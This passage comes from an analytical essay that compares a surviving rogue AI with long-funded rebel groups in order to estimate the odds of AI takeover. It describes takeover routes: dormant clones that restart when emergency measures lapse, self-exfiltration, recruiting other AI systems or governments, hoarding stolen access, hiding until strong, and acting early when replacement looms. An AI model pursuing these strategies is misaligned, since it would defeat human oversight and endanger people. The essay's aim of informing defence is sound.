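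The defenders' chances might grow instead. If the AI's annual chance of takeover stays at 1% while the annual chance of eradication starts at 0.5% and doubles every year, eradication becomes practically certain by the ninth year. The eventual chance of takeover is then about 7%.

| Yearly chance of takeover | Yearly chance of eradication | Takeover within ten years | Takeover eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
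| 1%, constant | 0.5%, constant | 9% | 67% |
| 0.1%, doubling | Zero | 72% | Certain |
| 1%, constant | 0.5%, doubling | 7% | 7% |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each year | Zero | 6% | Just under 10% |

If both chances grew at the same rate, the stalemate would end sooner, but the odds of takeover would stay the same. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows α or β for a rogue AI. In these examples, the eventual outcome depends much more on which side improves faster than on the chances in the first year.

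### How five funded rebellions ended

Civil wars offer some evidence about what changes the odds. The five rebel groups in the table all had substantial incomes and survived for at least ten years.

| Rebel group | Main income | How the war ended | What changed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNITA, Angola | Diamonds: $3.7 billion in 1992–97, about $100 million in 2000 | Ceasefire in April 2002, after the army killed its leader | It lost foreign bases in 1997 and its main strongholds in 1999 |
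| Revolutionary United Front (RUF), Sierra Leone | Diamonds: $25–125 million a year | Disarmament, complete by January 2002 | British and UN troops intervened |
| FARC, Colombia | Cocaine and extortion: at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Peace agreement in November 2016 | US aid strengthened the army |
| Taliban, Afghanistan | Opium, taxes and mining: $300 million to $1.6 billion a year | Captured Kabul in August 2021 | US forces withdrew |
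| Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), Syria | Customs fees, taxes and fuel sales: no reliable total | Captured Damascus in December 2024 | The government's foreign allies were weakened or busy elsewhere |

UNITA shows that a large income can lead rebels into a mistake. *Diamonds are a guerrilla's best friend* (Malaquias, 2001) describes how UNITA spent its diamond money on tanks and heavy artillery and changed from a guerrilla group into something close to a conventional army. Malaquias argues that sudden wealth made its leaders overconfident. The government still had far more air power, and UNITA's new army depended on fixed headquarters that the government could attack. UNITA stopped one offensive in March 1999, and in June the government army's chief of staff told parliament that UNITA had the upper hand. By October UNITA had lost both of its main strongholds and gone back to guerrilla warfare.

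Even then, few people expected the war to end soon. Malaquias wrote of an "enduring stalemate", and the Congressional Research Service's *Angola* reports that many observers thought UNITA could fight on in the bush indefinitely. On 22 February 2002, soldiers killed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, after reportedly tracking his group's satellite phone calls. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Rebel leader's death opens doors to peace in Angola*, a former leader of RENAMO, a Mozambican rebel group, warned against expecting peace, because people had also wrongly expected RENAMO to disappear when its leader died. But UNITA signed a ceasefire six weeks after Savimbi's death.

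Savimbi's death was probably not the only reason UNITA lost. According to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Cease Fire*, the army had already destroyed most of his defences, and defections had reached a record high. UNITA had also lost supply bases when friendly governments in two neighbouring countries fell in 1997. But it still had money. SADOCC (2001), a documentation centre on southern Africa, reports a UN estimate that UNITA had sold about $100 million of diamonds the previous year. Military pressure and the loss of foreign support therefore seem to have mattered more than income. A rogue AI with many equal copies would have no single leader to lose, although messages between copies could give away their locations.

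Outside intervention was more clearly decisive in Sierra Leone. In May 2000 the RUF took about 500 UN peacekeepers hostage, and Britain sent troops. The UN force grew to about 17,500, Guinea attacked the rebels from across the border, and the UN imposed sanctions on Liberia, whose president had supported the RUF. The rebels still had access to diamonds when this pressure began, but the income was not enough for them to withstand the forces against them.

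The FARC lost ground more slowly. The United States gave Colombia about $10 billion in aid from 2000, and the army used better intelligence and aircraft to kill several FARC leaders. The group shrank from about 20,000 fighters in 2002 to around 7,000 when it made peace. It could still earn money from cocaine, and some of its units rejected the agreement and went on trafficking. The outcome depended mainly on a stronger Colombian state and American support. The conflict also ended in a negotiated settlement, which the formula leaves out.

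In Afghanistan, the government lost its foreign support. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by a US government watchdog, puts the decision to withdraw American forces first among six short-term causes. The United States carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019 but limited them after its agreement with the Taliban in 2020. In May 2021 it withdrew the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft, although nobody expected the Afghan air force to support itself before 2030. Zan Times' *Six reasons why the Afghan government collapsed in 2021* (2022) describes another SIGAR report, which found that the Afghan government had not recognised that the Americans would actually leave. According to VOA, an army and police force of 300,000 collapsed during an 11-day offensive.

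The Taliban's income is not among the six causes SIGAR gives for the collapse of the government's forces, but SIGAR was not asking how the Taliban had lasted for two decades. Income probably helped the Taliban survive until they had a chance to win. Their survival may also have helped create that chance, since two US presidents decided to leave a war that showed no sign of ending. A stalemate can therefore make the weaker side more likely to win by exhausting the stronger side.

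HTS also benefited when the government it was fighting lost outside help. A ceasefire arranged by Russia and Turkey in 2020 had left HTS in control of much of Idlib, a province in northwest Syria, where it collected taxes, trained fighters and built drones. It attacked on 27 November 2024. By then, Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that had fought for Syria's president. Damascus fell on 8 December. Income contributed more directly here than in the other cases, because it paid for a better army. But if the government and its allies had not been weak, that army might have gained only a few towns.

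### Why these wars cannot give a rate

Two of these five groups (40%) won, about twice the share of rebel victories among finished civil wars in general. But the five are famous cases with dramatic endings, so they aren't evidence that funded rebels win more often. A list of five other funded groups could easily contain no victories, and one that included groups still fighting would contain fewer endings of any kind.

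The random sample that Fearon and Laitin studied is better evidence about causes. In 15 of the 23 wars that had ended, expert accounts suggested that a change in foreign military support had helped to end them. In all eight unfinished wars, continued foreign support seemed to be keeping the fighting going. The researchers judged that in most cases foreign governments changed their policy for reasons unconnected with the course of the war, not because the side they backed was about to lose. These were preliminary judgements in a draft paper, by researchers whose own model had predicted the result, but they suggest that foreign support often matters in ordinary cases as well as famous ones.

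Their data also show that rebels who win usually do so early. Among wars for control of the central government, the median rebel victory took 4 years. Wars that the government won while making small concessions lasted a median of 13 years, and the unfinished wars had already lasted a median of 14. The Taliban and HTS are therefore unusual. If strong rebels tend to win quickly, a long stalemate is some evidence that the challenger has a low chance of winning, but that chance can rise later, as it did in Afghanistan.

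### How a surviving AI might gain

Gruetzemacher sorts hostile AI systems by how capable they are and how deeply they are embedded in the systems people use. One of his categories is a swarm of moderately capable agents that copy themselves and are hard to eradicate because they are so widespread. This is close to the persistent AI in the comparison with rebels. His worst case is an AI that is both widely embedded and highly capable. A surviving AI might develop from the swarm into this worst case, or its opponents might become weak enough that it could win without doing so.

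A crisis could suddenly weaken the AI's opponents. A war between major powers might end cooperation on searching data centres, and a financial collapse might bankrupt the companies that monitor them. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI could leave dormant clones, and imagines a small program that follows the news and restarts the AI when emergency measures seem to be ending. A similar program could restart it when a war breaks out.

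Defenders would be especially vulnerable if they relied on help that could disappear. SIGAR found that Afghan forces depended on American air support, intelligence and logistics because US troops had often done these jobs for them. A country could depend in the same way on one foreign company for the AI that protects its networks. But a crisis that cut off electricity or networks might hurt a rogue AI too. Defenders could also prepare by keeping spare equipment, training staff to work without outside help and making agreements that would survive a political dispute.

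A jump in available AI capability might help a rogue AI even if nothing went wrong elsewhere, because the AI could download a much better open model and run it on machines it already controlled. A newly escaped AI goes through what Gruetzemacher calls a self-exfiltration window, a short period when it is highly capable but still depends on a few machines that people can identify. An AI that spread first and became highly capable later might avoid that period.

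Defenders would usually have the better model first and could use it to find and fix weaknesses before the AI could exploit them. However, some organisations take months or years to install fixes, and an attacker may need only one that hasn't installed them. A six-month lead would therefore help a well-run bank more than a neglected water company.

A rogue AI might also gain strength by finding allies. Foreign governments often help rebels, and in Fearon and Laitin's random sample, 25 of 32 conflicts involved significant foreign military support for one side or the other. A government might offer a rogue AI chips and electricity in return for attacks on that government's rivals. This would remove the compute shortage that otherwise limits the AI's growth, and give other governments a reason to hesitate before attacking the machines it used.

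A government that sheltered the AI might try to seize it, and neither could trust the other to keep their agreement once the balance of strength changed. Governments hunting the AI could also threaten sanctions against anyone who sheltered it, as the UN did to Liberia for supporting the RUF.

Other AI systems might be more useful allies, because companies would already have given them access to valuable machines. If many shared the rogue AI's aims, it could gain influence without buying any chips. But any system it approached might report it, and defenders could set up fake recruits to catch it. Better methods for checking what deployed systems are trying to do would make recruitment harder.

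A fourth possibility is that an AI might save money, recruit human accomplices, and collect stolen passwords and hidden access to companies until it had enough to attack. Savings do not ensure victory. UNITA collapsed even though, according to the Christian Science Monitor, it had stockpiled billions of dollars' worth of diamonds. Much of what an AI collected would also lose its value as companies changed passwords, repaired software and replaced old machines. The AI would have to gain access faster than it lost it, just as its compute would have to grow faster than everyone else's.

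Time might help the AI even if it accumulated nothing. Gruetzemacher describes a gradual loss of control in which people come to depend on AI for essential work and lose the skills to do it themselves. Emergency shutdowns would then become more disruptive every year, and governments would be less willing to order them. People could prevent this by practising manual operation and keeping switches that only humans can use. He thinks strong preparations like these might also deter an AI, because it would be less sure a takeover attempt would succeed.

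Defenders do not always learn from a long conflict. Colombia's army became much better at finding its enemies, but in Afghanistan the United States spent nearly $90 billion on forces that still could not support themselves. Part of the problem was measurement. According to SIGAR, the Defense Department changed its assessment methods five times during the US troop increase after 2009, and its figures concealed poor leadership and corruption. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces* recommends giving more weight to morale in future assessments. People fighting a rogue AI could make a similar mistake if they counted the servers they had cleaned without checking how quickly the AI replaced them.

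### Would an AI that could win stay hidden?

An AI that expected to become strong enough to take over later would have good reason to avoid attention until then. If it revealed itself, people would hunt for it, and software does not age while it waits. On this view, a visible stalemate is reassuring, because an AI that people have already noticed is probably too weak or too careless to win.

This objection has some force. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 rogue AIs could eventually take over, and that people discover early on 20% of those but 80% of the rest. They would discover 740 AIs, of which only 20, or about 3%, could eventually take over, compared with 10% of all rogue AIs. But 80 of the 260 undiscovered AIs, or 31%, could take over, so any hidden AIs would be more worrying than the discovered ones.

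The reassurance is weaker if an AI cannot control whether people notice it. Its payments or thefts might reveal it, or one careless copy could expose an otherwise well-hidden group. If people discovered 60% of the AIs that could eventually win, a discovered AI's chance of winning would be about 8%, only slightly below the original 10%. People might also have found only part of an AI and mistaken it for the whole.

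Some AIs might act early because waiting would be worse for them. Gruetzemacher suggests that systems that know they will soon be replaced may take significant risks. If an AI expected a newer model with different aims to make it obsolete within a year, it might prefer even a small chance of success now to waiting. Its attempt would be evidence that it was short of time, but weaker evidence of what it could have done with ten more years.

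Visible weakness can also be temporary. The Taliban and HTS operated openly for years, and their enemies knew roughly where they were. Both were too weak to win at first, but won after the balance of strength changed. An AI could likewise be too weak to win when people discover it and become dangerous later, if its pursuers lose interest or it obtains a much better model.
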